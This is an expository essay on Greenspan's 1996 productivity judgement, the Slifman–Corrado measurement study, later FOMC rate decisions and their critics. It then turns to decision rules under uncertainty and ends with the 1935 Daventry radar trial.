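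*Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* (Slifman and Corrado, 1996) began with the national accounts for all nonfarm business. The Bureau of Economic Analysis already published income and output for most corporations. Slifman and Corrado subtracted the corporations from the total, which left the unincorporated businesses, mainly sole proprietors and partnerships. These included builders, small shops, doctors and lawyers, and nearly half of their income came from services. For each group, Slifman and Corrado divided price-adjusted output by hours worked. They also divided the group's pay, profits, interest and taxes by its output, so that costs and profits per unit added up to the group's price. The table shows average annual growth in output per hour, in percent.

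| | 1960–73 | 1973–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business outside farming | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Manufacturing corporations | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Other corporations outside finance | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Financial corporations | 0.0 | 4.1 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| Unincorporated businesses | 4.8 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Angell's missing culprit was unincorporated businesses, which made up just under a quarter of the total. According to the published data, their output per hour had fallen for more than two decades, and the rates in the table add up to a fall of about 18%.

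Slifman and Corrado then reached a similar result by a different method, using output and hours by industry. Between 1977 and 1994, productivity in services fell by 0.56% a year. In legal services it fell by 2.77% a year, which would mean that an hour of legal work produced 38% less in 1994 than in 1977. In health services, productivity fell by 27% over the same period.

This was hard to believe given the sector's costs and profits. If a business produces less per hour every year while wages rise, it should lose money and eventually close. Yet the owners of unincorporated businesses had kept roughly the same share of their sector's income since the 1970s. According to the accounts, they did this by raising prices 6.7% a year since 1976, compared with 4% for corporations. Slifman and Corrado considered whether that could have happened. It would have required customers who didn't mind the prices,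 or barriers that kept competitors out, across a large part of the economy for twenty years. A more likely explanation was that the price indexes were wrong. If the sector's prices had risen as slowly as those of corporations, its productivity would have grown by roughly 2% a year.

At the November meeting, five days before the date on the published study, Jordan described one way this error can arise. He said that when a self-employed person sells business services, statisticians define output as the person's labour, so they count any increase in the person's earnings as inflation.

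To estimate the size of the measurement error, Slifman and Corrado assumed that productivity had been flat in the service industries where measured productivity had declined. This assumption raised estimated national productivity growth by nearly half a percentage point a year and lowered estimated inflation by the same amount. They noted that even zero growth was probably too pessimistic.

The method had a weakness, which they acknowledged. The price index for corporate output was inexact, and in the 1990s it had probably shifted a small amount of output from unincorporated businesses to corporations. If that was the only problem, the national total would be right and only the split between the two groups would be wrong. Greenspan answered in 2000 that such a shift could matter only if one group mainly supplied the other, and that builders, small shops, insurance agents and doctors mostly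 did not sell to corporations. His argument covers most of the unincorporated sector but not all of it, because legal, business and similar services accounted for about 23% of the income of sole proprietors and partnerships in the study's 1994 figures, and companies buy a lot of those services.

### Why a proven error was not a proven shift

Greenspan was delighted with the study, according to the journalist Bob Woodward. In his memoir, Greenspan called it the key piece of research he had used against colleagues who wanted an immediate rate rise. The published version is dated November, so he must have used its results before publication.

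The study gave him less evidence than he wanted. The measured productivity of unincorporated businesses fell by 0.5% a year both in the 1980s and from 1990 to 1996. Correcting the error in these figures raises growth by about the same amount in both periods, so it shows no acceleration. Productivity growth slowed in manufacturing corporations and did not change in other nonfinancial corporations. Anderson and Kliesen also concluded that the study did not support a productivity acceleration but made the published decline in services look implausible.

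The study removed an argument against Greenspan. In the earlier example, an official began with a 50% probability that a shift had started and lowered it to 47% after seeing weak figures. If the official learns that the figures are worthless, the probability returns to 50%. To go higher, the official needs evidence of a change, which has to come from orders, profits, inflation or the firms themselves.

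### Baker's objection

The American economist Dean Baker thinks the usual version of this story makes no sense. He quotes the *New York Times*, which wrote that Greenspan recognised the economy could grow faster than people thought because productivity was climbing faster than the official statistics implied. But output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so if statisticians understate productivity growth, they understate output growth by the same amount. The economy can grow faster than everyone thought, but it is already doing so, and it is no further from its limit than before. Baker says the real issue was how far unemployment could fall before inflation picked up. In the mid-1990s, most economists put that threshold, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment (NAIRU), at about 6%.

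The objection holds for a constant error, but not for one that grows. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in % a year, assuming that firms' margins stay constant and that the error comes from price indexes that overstate inflation.

| | Published figures | True figures, error of 1 point | True figures, error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Output per hour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
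| Unit labour cost | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Inflation | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If measured inflation has always been one point too high, true inflation was 2% last year and will be 2% next year. Any forecasting rule that economists derived from past published data already includes the error. The error matters to policy only because prices are closer to stable than they look. That would have been a relevant reply to Thomas Melzer, the president of the St. Louis Fed, who told the November meeting that 3% inflation was too high. But it gives no reason to expect that unemployment can fall further without inflation rising.

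Now suppose the error grows from one point to two because productivity has sped up where statisticians measure it worst. True inflation falls from 2% to 1% and stays lower until pay catches up. During those years, unemployment can be lower than before without inflation rising above its old rate. This is the kind of real extra room that Baker says the argument was about.

The study contains some evidence that the error in measured productivity growth was increasing in 1996, although Slifman and Corrado did not present it that way. National output should be the same whether statisticians add up spending or incomes, and the official productivity figures use spending. Measured from incomes, productivity growth was 0.1 points above the official rate in the 1980s and 0.3 points above it from 1990 to 1996. Measured productivity in services also fell faster, by 1.1% a year in 1990–94 compared with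 0.5% a year in the 1980s. If true productivity growth in services was zero throughout, the error there grew by 0.6 points, which is a little under 0.2 points for the whole economy. Together, the two changes add perhaps 0.4 points to the error in annual productivity growth. This is a rough figure from a short period that began with a recession, and it is far less than the 1.6-point rise in the trend that Kahn and Rich later estimated. But averages for the years since 1990 would barely show a shift that began in 1995.

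The gap between incomes and spending kept widening. Greenspan reported that by 2000, real income had grown 0.4 percentage points a year faster than real output since late 1992, the largest such divergence since the Second World War.

Inflation is the other evidence of a recent change. In the table, published inflation stays at 3% even when true inflation falls, because the faulty price indexes miss the fall. So if published inflation falls, a growing error in those indexes cannot be the cause. Either the price figures reflect productivity gains that the output figures miss, as could happen if statisticians fail to count some spending, or something unrelated to productivity is holding prices down.

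Published inflation was surprisingly low. Janet Yellen, then a governor, told the November meeting that every broad measure except the total consumer price index had been trending down since 1993. Robert Parry, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that the standard equations had overpredicted third-quarter inflation by a wide margin. The staff had just lowered their estimate of the NAIRU to 5.6%, still above the unemployment rate of 5.2%. Changes in statistical method had taken about 0.2 points off consumer price inflation in 1996, which explained only part of the improvement.

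This is the best evidence Greenspan had for a recent change, but it fits both his hypothesis and the explanation based on frightened workers. At the same meeting he told the committee that pay was rising by less than the equations predicted, and that the shortfall largely mirrored the rise in profit margins. If so, much of the surprise was in pay, not productivity. He thought workers' willingness to trade pay for security was "clearly a transitory phenomenon", in which case the room it created would disappear when they stopped making that trade.

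He also accepted the core of a point that Baker would make years later. He said that however badly the committee was underestimating productivity, inflationary pressure would follow if pay began to accelerate relative to actual productivity. He saw no credible evidence that this had started. By then he was asking whether costs had begun to speed up, which was easier to observe than the true rate of productivity growth. McDonough's economists had picked labour-intensive services as the place to look, where prices had always followed pay quickly. These services made up about 23% of the consumer price index, and pay in them was not yet speeding up.

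## Choosing the response: the September 1996 decision and its results

Greenspan's evidence did not settle whether productivity growth had risen, but the FOMC still had to set an interest rate. On 24 September 1996 it kept the federal funds rate at 5.25%. This put off a decision until the next meeting, seven weeks later, and the committee's instructions for the interim leaned towards a rise. The choice was more modest than the bold bet on a chairman's hunch that people often describe.

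### Who wanted a rise

Pressure for a rise in interest rates had been growing since the summer. In *Inside the FOMC*, Laurence Meyer describes his first meeting as a governor, on 2 and 3 July 1996. The staff told the committee that the economy had grown at an annual rate of about 3% in the first half of the year, while potential output was growing at only 2%. By a common rule of thumb, a year of growth one point above potential lowers the unemployment rate by about half a point. The staff and some members thought unemployment was already low enough to push up pay, and then prices. Greenspan's strong support for the productivity explanation surprised Meyer, who was not convinced.

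Unemployment then fell from 5.4% in July to 5.1% in August. Pay was rising faster, and a higher minimum wage was about to take effect. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's September meeting, the staff expected inflation to stay somewhat higher than it had been in recent years, and members generally agreed that inflation was more likely to rise than to fall. Most of those who voted to wait therefore shared some of Gary Stern's worry.

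The vote of eleven to one makes the committee look more united than it was. The St. Louis Fed cites Ben Bernanke, a later chairman, who wrote that a "substantial minority" favoured tighter policy in the second half of 1996. Seven regional bank presidents attended the September meeting without a vote, and a few members who supported the hold said the decision was close and that they could have voted for a slight rate rise. Janet Yellen and Meyer both voted with Greenspan, although *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) summarises the standard story as one in which he held out against colleagues including Yellen.

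The Los Angeles Times' *Fed Leaves Interest Rates Alone; Slowdown Seen* reported that the September meeting was the last before the presidential election and that President Clinton, who seldom commented on the Federal Reserve, said he was glad about the decision. The committee had also held rates in July and August, which weakens the suspicion that it held them in September because the election was six weeks away.

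### Why waiting was cheap

The majority thought waiting would do little harm, mainly because the policy rate was already close to where it should be in the longer run. According to the Federal Reserve's August minutes, several members had said that real interest rates (rates minus inflation) were not unusually low. With the policy rate at 5.25% and consumer price inflation around 3%, the real rate was a little over 2%. The majority also thought any rise in inflation would probably be small and gradual, so the committee would have time to respond.

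Raising rates also risked an overreaction from investors, who might have seen it as the first of several rises because the committee's last three moves had been cuts. If the economy was already slowing, as the summer's figures suggested, a sharp fall in share and bond prices could have done serious damage. The dissenting view in August was that any overreaction would be short-lived and that inflation would be harder to deal with later.

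The arithmetic supports the majority's decision to wait. Putting off a quarter-point rise until the next meeting would have lowered the average interest rate over the following year by only about 0.03 percentage points, and a six-month delay would have lowered it by only about 0.12 points. Delay becomes harmful when a committee repeats it for years, or when people start to doubt that it will ever act.

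To guard against that, the committee kept a bias towards tightening in its directive, the instruction it gives to the New York Fed, which carries out its decisions. The directive expressed this bias by stating that somewhat higher rates "would" be acceptable before the next meeting, while slightly lower rates "might" be. Members agreed that they should raise rates promptly if new information made higher inflation more likely. The Federal Reserve published the minutes in November, after the next meeting, so the bias guided officials during the seven weeks between meetings but gave no signal to investors.

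The bias was flawed because nobody said what information would be enough to act on. The August directive had the same bias, and the unemployment rate then fell by 0.3 points in a month, the kind of news that worried the staff. The committee did not act, because growth in spending had slowed and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy prices) was steady or falling. Those were reasonable grounds for waiting, but a committee that decides what counts as a warning only after seeing the data can easily find a reason to wait.

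### From a quarter-point rise to three cuts

The next figures supported the decision to hold rates. The Federal Reserve's *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (1996), a staff report dated 6 November, shows that the economy had slowed considerably in the third quarter. Wage increases had been subdued, and the trend in core inflation showed no discernible change.

In March 1997, six months after Stern's dissent, the FOMC raised the rate to 5.5%. It cited "persisting strength in demand", which it said was increasing the risk of inflation. Core inflation kept drifting down through 1997, and unemployment reached 4.7% in December, below the staff's July 1996 estimates of the NAIRU, which were between 5.5% and 6%.

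The committee did not cut the rate as inflation fell, so the real rate rose to about 3% in 1997, about as high as at the peak of the 1994–95 tightening, when the FOMC was trying to slow the economy. The St. Louis Fed therefore describes policy between 1996 and 1998 as relatively tight. Greenspan had talked his colleagues out of an earlier increase, but he did not use his theory to argue for a cut.

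The Federal Reserve cut rates in late 1998 because a debt crisis in Asia, a Russian default and the collapse of a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, had shaken financial markets. Productivity played no part in the decision. On 21 September Greenspan told colleagues that there seemed to be "some disposition to move rates down", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* (1998). Three quarter-point cuts took the rate to 4.75%.

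### How faster productivity growth became an inflation risk

Up to this point the committee had treated productivity gains as helping to hold down inflation, because they lowered unit costs, but between 1998 and 2000 it came to see them as a threat. Anderson and Kliesen trace this change through the transcripts.

In June 1998 Greenspan told the committee that everyone had underestimated demand and overestimated inflation, and that the crucial error had been about productivity. Faster productivity growth made investors expect higher profits, so share prices rose. Shareholders felt richer and spent more. He called this a virtuous circle, since costs were also growing more slowly and there was no inflation yet.

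Donald Kohn showed the committee that faster productivity growth could require higher interest rates. In a staff simulation, productivity growth rose by one percentage point in 1999 and stayed at the higher rate for a decade. Firms invested more, and households spent more because they expected higher lifetime incomes. The extra demand came early while the extra supply arrived only year by year, so interest rates had to rise in the meantime to stop inflation.

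A worker who earns $50,000 a year and learns that their real pay will grow by 2% a year instead of 1% can expect to earn about $61,000 in ten years instead of $55,000. If they start spending half of that difference now, their spending rises by nearly $3,000 this year, while their output rises by only about $500 more than it would have. If millions of people do this, demand exceeds what the economy can produce.

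Economists express the same point through the neutral real interest rate, the rate at which demand matches what the economy can produce. In the textbook growth model:

neutral real rate = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, g is the long-run growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how strongly people want to keep their spending level over time. If θ is 1, a 1.6-point rise in growth, the size of the shift Kahn and Rich estimated for the 1990s, raises the neutral rate by 1.6 points. Estimates of θ vary widely, and other forces also affect the neutral rate, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

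At the May 1999 meeting Alfred Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, used this argument to call for a quarter-point rate rise. Spending by American households and firms had grown at an annual rate of 7½% in the first quarter, far faster than output could grow for long. Greenspan persuaded the committee to wait, but it raised the rate in June and again in August. According to CNNfn's *Fed backed Aug. hike 9-1* (1999), the August decision brought the rate back to 5.25%, where it had been in September 1996.

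Greenspan was still asking in August where the inflation was, even as he recommended the rise. In October he argued at length to the committee against moving faster. Official productivity growth had itself been increasing by about half a point a year since early 1997, yet the staff always assumed that it would stop increasing, so they kept forecasting too little growth and too much inflation. He accepted that pay would eventually outrun productivity, and the disagreement was about when that would happen.

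He was right about the staff's past errors, but his alternative could not stay accurate for long. If productivity growth kept rising by half a point a year, it would be 2½ points higher after five years, and no rich country has sustained growth that fast. The staff moved towards his view anyway. By August 2000 they were forecasting trend growth of 3¾% for 2001, while Kahn and Rich later put the new trend at 2.9%. After years of underestimating the trend, the staff had begun to overestimate it, and a recession began within a year.

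By 2000 Greenspan wanted higher rates too. In February he argued that share prices could not go on rising faster than incomes, though he warned that too aggressive a move could "crack" the market. The FOMC raised the rate in small steps to 6%, then by half a point to 6.5% in May. At the May meeting he dismissed an estimate that productivity had grown at a rate of only 1½% in the first quarter. He preferred a figure of 6% for nonfinancial corporations, calculated from their incomes and profits. He had also distrusted weak productivity figures in 1996, but had used that as a reason to hold the rate rather than raise it.

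The two positions are consistent, because an unexpected gain in productivity lowers costs at first, while the expectation of further gains raises demand. But the committee could not tell how large either effect was. Anderson and Kliesen found no evidence in the committee's materials for the strong effect of share prices on spending that Greenspan's argument required, and economists at the New York Fed and the Board disagreed about its size. In August 1999, only a few meetings after worrying about faster productivity growth, members also began to worry that slower growth would cause inflation. Because the theory implied higher rates in either case, it gave the committee little help in choosing a rate.

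Governor Edward Gramlich urged caution in June 2000. He estimated that long-run core inflation was about 2% and the long-run real rate about 4%, so a balanced economy needed a policy rate of at least 6%. Adding half a point to guard against inflation gave 6.5%, the rate already in place. The committee kept it there until January 2001, then began cutting as the economy weakened.

The table compares the policy rate with consumer price inflation. The real rate for 1997 is the St. Louis Fed's estimate, and the inflation rates for 1999 and 2000 come from Anderson and Kliesen.

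| | Policy rate (%) | Inflation (%) | Real rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | 5.25 | about 3 | about 2¼ |
| 1997, after the March rise | 5.5 | about 2½ | about 3 |
| Early 1999 | 4.75 | 1 to 2 | 2¾ to 3¾ |
| Late 2000 | 6.5 | 3 to 4 | 2½ to 3½ |

By this measure, the rate increases of 1999 and 2000 only kept up with inflation. But part of the rise in inflation came from oil, and core inflation rose much less. Relative to core inflation, the real rate rose by more than a percentage point.

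### Why inflation stayed low

Faster productivity growth was only one of several possible reasons for low inflation in 1996. Others mentioned in the minutes were intense competition, job insecurity and slow growth in the cost of benefits, mainly health insurance. Cheap imports also helped hold inflation down, and the dollar's strong rise after 1995 made them even cheaper.

These other forces were large enough to matter. Benefits made up a little over a quarter of American workers' total pay. If benefit costs grow by 2% a year instead of 5%, total pay grows about 0.8 points more slowly, which lowers unit labour cost as much as an extra 0.8 points of productivity growth would. If imports are an eighth of what people buy, and their prices fall by 2% a year instead of rising by 2%, inflation is half a point lower. An economist looking only at prices in September 1996 could have explained the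 low inflation without a technology shift.

But these forces explain the later years less well. In 1998 pay in corporations outside finance grew by 4%, so their workers were not settling for unusually small increases, yet unit labour cost hardly rose. Early in 1999 Greenspan gave up the idea that workers' fear was holding down pay, saying that the fear had, if anything, eased while pay growth was still flat or falling. He now thought that world trade had taken away firms' power to raise prices, much as the gold standard once had.

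Technology also lowered inflation by making computers cheaper. Greenspan told the committee that prices of computers, communications equipment and similar goods had fallen by about 4% a year in the early 1990s and were now falling by 17% or 18%. He said these goods were only a few per cent of national output. If their share was 3%, the faster fall took about 0.4 percentage points off overall inflation. This was an effect of the technology shift, but it came from the firms that made the equipment and did not show that their customers had become more productive.

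The other forces then reversed. In October 1999 Meyer listed nine reasons to expect higher inflation, including rebounds in import prices and benefit costs. Core inflation rose by about half a point over the following year. This suggests that luck explained part of the earlier good news but not most of it, because unemployment had by then fallen to about 4%, far below the level at which the 1996 models predicted serious trouble.

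### The critics' case

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, argues in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation* (Financial Times, 2026) that the Greenspan legend leaves out what happened next. He accepts that Greenspan saw the productivity shift earlier than most, and that the shift may have held down prices in its early years. In May 1999 Greenspan was still crediting the shift with lowering inflation. The Federal Reserve raised rates the next month, and core inflation rose until the 2001 recession was well under way. Furman thinks that without the recession inflation would probably have gone well above what the Federal Reserve could accept.

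That last claim is uncertain because core inflation was rising from a low level, and Gramlich's June 2000 estimate of its long-run rate was 2%, the same as the FOMC's present target. But Furman is right that the episode gives little support to people who want lower rates because of a productivity boom. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, calls the Trump administration's account of the 1990s "rather distorted", according to Fortune (2026).

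Klein goes further and thinks policy was too loose during the boom. He accepts that the gains were large, estimating that the boom left output per hour 14% above its old trend. But he argues that interest rates failed to keep up, and that this made the surge in investment less sustainable and helped cause the later housing bubble. Bernard Connolly makes the related argument in The International Economy that a capitalist economy needs a positive link between the expected return on investment and the real interest rate. If returns look much better and borrowing costs barely change, firms bring forward projects they would otherwise have spread over several years, and investment slumps once they have finished.

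Klein and the St. Louis Fed can both cite the real rate of about 3% in 1997 as support. That rate was high relative to the old neutral rate, but may have been low if faster productivity growth had raised the neutral rate. Falling core inflation suggests that it was high enough to control prices. Share prices are better evidence for Klein. In December 1996 Greenspan asked publicly whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices, and the market dipped and then kept rising. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index tripled before the end of the decade and then lost nearly four-fifths of its value (Roytburg, 2026, *The man who invented the Fed's magic trick just died*).

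It is hard to blame this on the decision to hold rates in September 1996. The Nasdaq kept rising through four quarter-point increases between June 1999 and February 2000, so a single increase in 1996 would hardly have stopped it. Greenspan believed that only a rate increase large enough to damage the whole economy would deflate the bubble. The link to the housing boom is weaker still. If that boom lasted eight years, as Klein says, it included 2003, when the FOMC cut the rate to 1% for reasons that had little to do with the 1996 decision. Alan Blinder told Roytburg that the Federal Reserve knew enough about bad mortgage lending to crack down on it as a bank supervisor, whatever it did with interest rates.

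The critics' case is much stronger for the first half of 1999. The committee had cut the rate by three-quarters of a point in response to a financial crisis, and early that year William Poole, Melzer's successor at the St. Louis Fed, pointed out that the crisis was mostly over. Demand was growing far faster than output could. In May Meyer asked whether the committee should keep the full cut when the forecast behind it had changed so much. The committee still waited, although the reasons that had made waiting low-risk in 1996 were all weaker.

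The benefit was lower unemployment, which fell from 5.1% in August 1996 to about 4% in 2000. In a labour force of around 140 million, that meant roughly 1.5 million fewer people out of work. If the committee had instead pushed unemployment up to 5.6%, the level the staff considered safe in November 1996, about 2.2 million more people would have been unemployed in 2000. The September hold accounts for only a small part of this, because the choice was between holding interest rates and raising them by a quarter of a point. Most of the gain came from the committee's repeated decisions, over almost three years, not to force unemployment back up. The gains seem to outweigh a rise in core inflation of half a point or even a full point. It is harder to say whether they outweigh the share bubble, since nobody knows how much smaller the bubble would have been with higher rates.

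### Skill, luck and the decision itself

Blinder, who was the Federal Reserve's vice chairman until early 1996, thought at the time that Greenspan was wrong. He now says that Greenspan saw something real before the data showed it. Asked whether this was genius or luck, he compared it to Joe DiMaggio's 56-game hitting streak in baseball, which he said took some luck but was "mostly skill". His view carries some weight because he had disagreed with Greenspan, but a single episode is weaker evidence of skill than a 56-game streak. Greenspan had also been suggesting a higher trend since 1992, about three years before the date economists now give for the shift, and a forecaster who expects the same thing for long enough has a good chance of eventually being right.

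A column on ArcaMax puts more weight on luck over Greenspan's whole career. He took over from Paul Volcker, who had fought a long and unpopular battle against inflation, and for most of his time in office energy was cheap and health costs were slowing. People expected inflation to stay low, which made it less likely that one strong year for jobs would start a wage-price spiral. But Greenspan also earned some of this advantage. Starting in February 1994, the FOMC raised the federal funds rate from 3% to 6% in about a year, before inflation had risen, and inflation stayed near 3%.

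The quality of the September decision depends on what would have happened if Greenspan had been wrong. If trend productivity growth had been about 1%, as the staff believed, pay increases would have pushed up unit labour costs faster, firms would have passed those costs on over the next year or two, and the committee would have had to raise rates by more than it did in 1997. Stern was right that this could have been disruptive. But the FOMC had tightened sharply only two years earlier without causing a recession, and it was starting from a rate not far from where it should be. A member who thought Greenspan was probably mistaken could therefore still have voted to wait, and according to the minutes, several members with such doubts did.

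## When to act: error costs, quick tests and slow remedies

The FOMC members who doubted Greenspan's theory but voted with him in September 1996 were weighing the probability of a technology shift against the harm each possible error would do. Other institutions can make the same comparison with a short formula.

### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that the shift is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is how much worse off the institution is if it acts on an unreal shift than if it had waited. Let M be the cost of a late response, which is how much worse off it is if it waits during a real shift than if it had acted. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and waiting carries one of p × M, so acting is better when

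p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If F is 1 and M is 4, the threshold is 20%, so an official should act at any probability above that, even if they think the shift is probably not real. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a late response, it is 80%.

M is only the damage that acting early would prevent. People often overstate it by counting all the damage that a shift would do. If a new weapon would cause losses of 10 but an early response would cut them to 6, M is 4. If a response would prevent nothing, M is zero and the threshold is 100%, however much damage the weapon would do.

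### What anecdotes add to the odds

Anecdotal evidence changes p, and the calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new sign, which is the chance of seeing the sign if the shift is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the shift is not. If 80% of executives would report large gains during a real shift, and 40% would report them without one because they like the technology or had a good year, each such report has a likelihood ratio of 2.

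Three independent reports multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and p rises from 10% to about 47%, far above the 20% threshold.

If all three executives are instead repeating what one consultant told them, the second and third reports add nothing, because those executives would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. The odds become 2 to 9, and p reaches only about 18%, which is below the threshold. The official hears the same words in both cases, so to tell them apart, the official has to ask each executive how they know, and whether the figure came from the firm's own payroll and output records or from a conference.

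With the same numbers, an executive's report of no gains also counts, with a likelihood ratio of 20% to 60%, or one-third. Two reports of gains and one of no gains therefore raise p only to about 13%. A central banker who passes on success stories and never asks about failures will reach a much higher p from the same firms. Reports from sources who are almost always enthusiastic are weak evidence. If an executive would praise new software 95% of the time in a real shift and 90% of the time otherwise, an official starting at 10% would need about fifteen such independent reports to reach the threshold.

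### Waiting, reversing and taking small steps

The rule so far assumes the decision is final, but most institutions can look again later. Suppose the next look will settle the question, and that acting then instead of now costs an extra d if the shift is real. Waiting has an expected cost of p × d, so the threshold for acting now becomes F / (F + d). If d is 0.5, the threshold rises from 20% to 67%. With the probability of a shift at 47%, the official should wait, even though acting now would be better than never acting.

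The threshold falls again if the institution can undo its action. If it can recover nine-tenths of the cost of a false alarm, F drops to 0.1 and the threshold to about 17%. Even the reports from the three executives who were repeating one consultant would then be enough to justify a reversible step.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the case for waiting in 1974, using the development of natural areas as their example. A planner who preserves a valley can still flood it later, but flooding it is permanent. They showed that uncertainty, together with the chance to learn, is a reason to hold back even when development looks slightly better on average. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one unit a year, which sells for $200 today. Next year the price will change permanently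 to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm should wait even though building now would make money.

These arguments support waiting only when the resulting losses are small or recoverable. For example, if a spy copies a document this year, the owner can't make it secret again by learning more next year.

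In 1967 the Yale economist William Brainard gave a reason for taking small steps. Suppose a policymaker wants to move the economy by one unit. One unit of policy does this on average, but its effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of s. A bigger step closes more of the gap but makes the result more uncertain. If the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, the best step is 1 / (1 + s²) units of policy. That is 80% of what seems necessary when s is 0.5, and half when s is 1.

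A similar calculation works when the institution is unsure whether the shift is real. If it can choose any size of response and the costs F and M grow with the square of the error, the best share of the full response is pM / (pM + (1 − p)F). The table applies this formula to the earlier examples, with F = 1 and M = 4.

| What the official has heard | Probability of a real shift | All-or-nothing choice | Best adjustable response |
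|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | Wait | 31% of the full response |
| Three reports from one source | 18% | Wait | 47% |
| Two independent reports | 31% | Act | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 47% | Act | 78% |

An institution that can adjust the size of its response does not need to wait for a threshold, and should do something even when the probability of a shift is 10%. Interest rates suit this approach because a committee can move them by a quarter of a point and later reverse the change. The approach fails when a partial response achieves little, as with a warning system that covers half a coastline.

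### Greenspan's version, and setting triggers

Greenspan described this kind of reasoning, which he called risk management, to the American Economic Association in January 2004. According to *Risk Management in Monetary Policymaking* (Kliesen, 2023), policymakers using this approach identify the sources of risk, estimate their size where they can, and assess the harm from responding or not responding to each one. Greenspan's example of insurance was the rate cuts of 1998, which the committee made because of a low-probability risk of severe disruption in financial markets, even though the American economy seemed to need no help.

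The threshold rule can justify that decision. If a needless cut costs 1 and a financial collapse that the cut could have prevented costs 50, the threshold is about 2%. But the rule is easy to abuse, since anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution. An official who claims a very large M should have to show how the proposed response would prevent the loss.

Economists disagree about whether Greenspan was following such a rule. Martin Feldstein of Harvard read the 2004 speech as Bayesian decision-making, with a probability for every possible state of the world. Blinder and Reis (2005), in *Understanding the Greenspan Standard*, think his approach was looser. They argue that policymakers can quantify only a few risks with any confidence, and compare the approach to that of managers putting out fires, who deal with the most pressing problem of the day. They also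 see a virtue in choices that work tolerably well under many assumptions, even if they are not the best under any one.

Milton Friedman's objection applies to both readings. He told Congress in 1959 that nobody "really knows how to lean today against next year's wind". The formula won't help officials who can't estimate p at all, but they rarely need a precise figure. If the threshold is 20%, an official who can only place p between 30% and 60% already has grounds to act. One whose range runs from 10% to 40% should look for more evidence or a reversible step.

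Blinder and Reis describe Greenspan's method as one meeting at a time, with no commitment to any future action. That kept his options open, but it did nothing to stop a committee from reinterpreting each new figure to suit what it already believed. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that starts, strengthens or ends a response. Before the next survey, the official at 18%, just short of the threshold, writes down an 80% chance that the survey will show faster output growth at the firms that bought the new equipment if the shift is real, and a 40% chance if it is not. If the survey shows faster growth, p rises to 31% and the response starts. If not, p falls to 7% and preparations stop. The FOMC's leaning towards a rate rise in August and September 1996 had no such trigger.

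Nobody can list in advance every kind of news that should trigger action. A list based on inflation and jobs would not have included the 1998 crisis. Blinder and Reis estimated a statistical rule that reproduces most of Greenspan's rate decisions from unemployment and inflation, and in late 1998 the actual rate was almost half a percentage point below the rate the rule implied. Triggers work best for evidence that officials expect to see, as long as officials can also act on evidence that surprises them. A trigger also has to come early enough for the response to work, so officials can't wait for proof when the response takes ten years.

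### A quick test: Daventry, February 1935

British air defence in the early 1930s depended on spotting bombers by eye or ear, which gave a few minutes' warning at best. The Air Ministry set up a scientific committee to look for something better. Henry Tizard, a chemist, chaired it, and it first met in January 1935. Around the same time Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, asked Robert Watson-Watt whether a beam of radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt ran a government radio laboratory at Slough. Inventors had promised such "death rays" for years. The ministry had offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, but nobody had won the prize.

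Watson-Watt ruled out the death ray with a pencil-and-paper calculation. He asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water, about the amount of blood in a man, from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 km. Heating the water takes about 74,000 joules. If the transmitter sends its energy equally in all directions, and the man presents one square metre to it and stays in range for ten minutes, it needs a power of about 39 gigawatts, hundreds of thousands of times that of a large broadcasting station of the period. Even with an aerial that concentrated the beam a thousandfold, the power needed would have been far out of reach.

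Wilkins then suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead. Post Office engineers had noticed that passing aircraft disturbed their short-wave reception, so he reasoned that aircraft must reflect radio waves and that a sensitive receiver might pick up the reflection. He calculated that the reflection would probably be strong enough, because a bomber's wings were about 25 metres across, half the length of a 50-metre radio wave, and would act like a tuned aerial.

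Watson-Watt sent the figures to the ministry in February. Hugh Dowding, who controlled its research spending, was interested but wanted to see a demonstration before releasing about £10,000.

The trial took place two weeks later, on 26 February. It used an existing BBC transmitter at Daventry, in the English Midlands, which broadcast overseas on a wavelength of 49 metres at about 10 kilowatts. Wilkins put a receiver in a van in a field several miles away. Its two aerials were connected so that the direct signal from Daventry almost cancelled out, which let the receiver show a weak reflection. A Heyford bomber then flew back and forth through the beam at about 6,000 feet. As it came near, the line on the receiver's screen grew and shrank in a regular rhythm, and the observers could follow the aircraft out to about eight miles.

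This showed that an ordinary bomber reflects enough radio energy to detect, and that Wilkins's calculations were about right. It did not show how to find the aircraft's distance, height or direction. Eight miles also gave no useful warning, because a bomber flying at 150 miles an hour covers it in about three minutes. Getting more range would be hard because the power of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the transmitter power unless the aerials or receiver improve.

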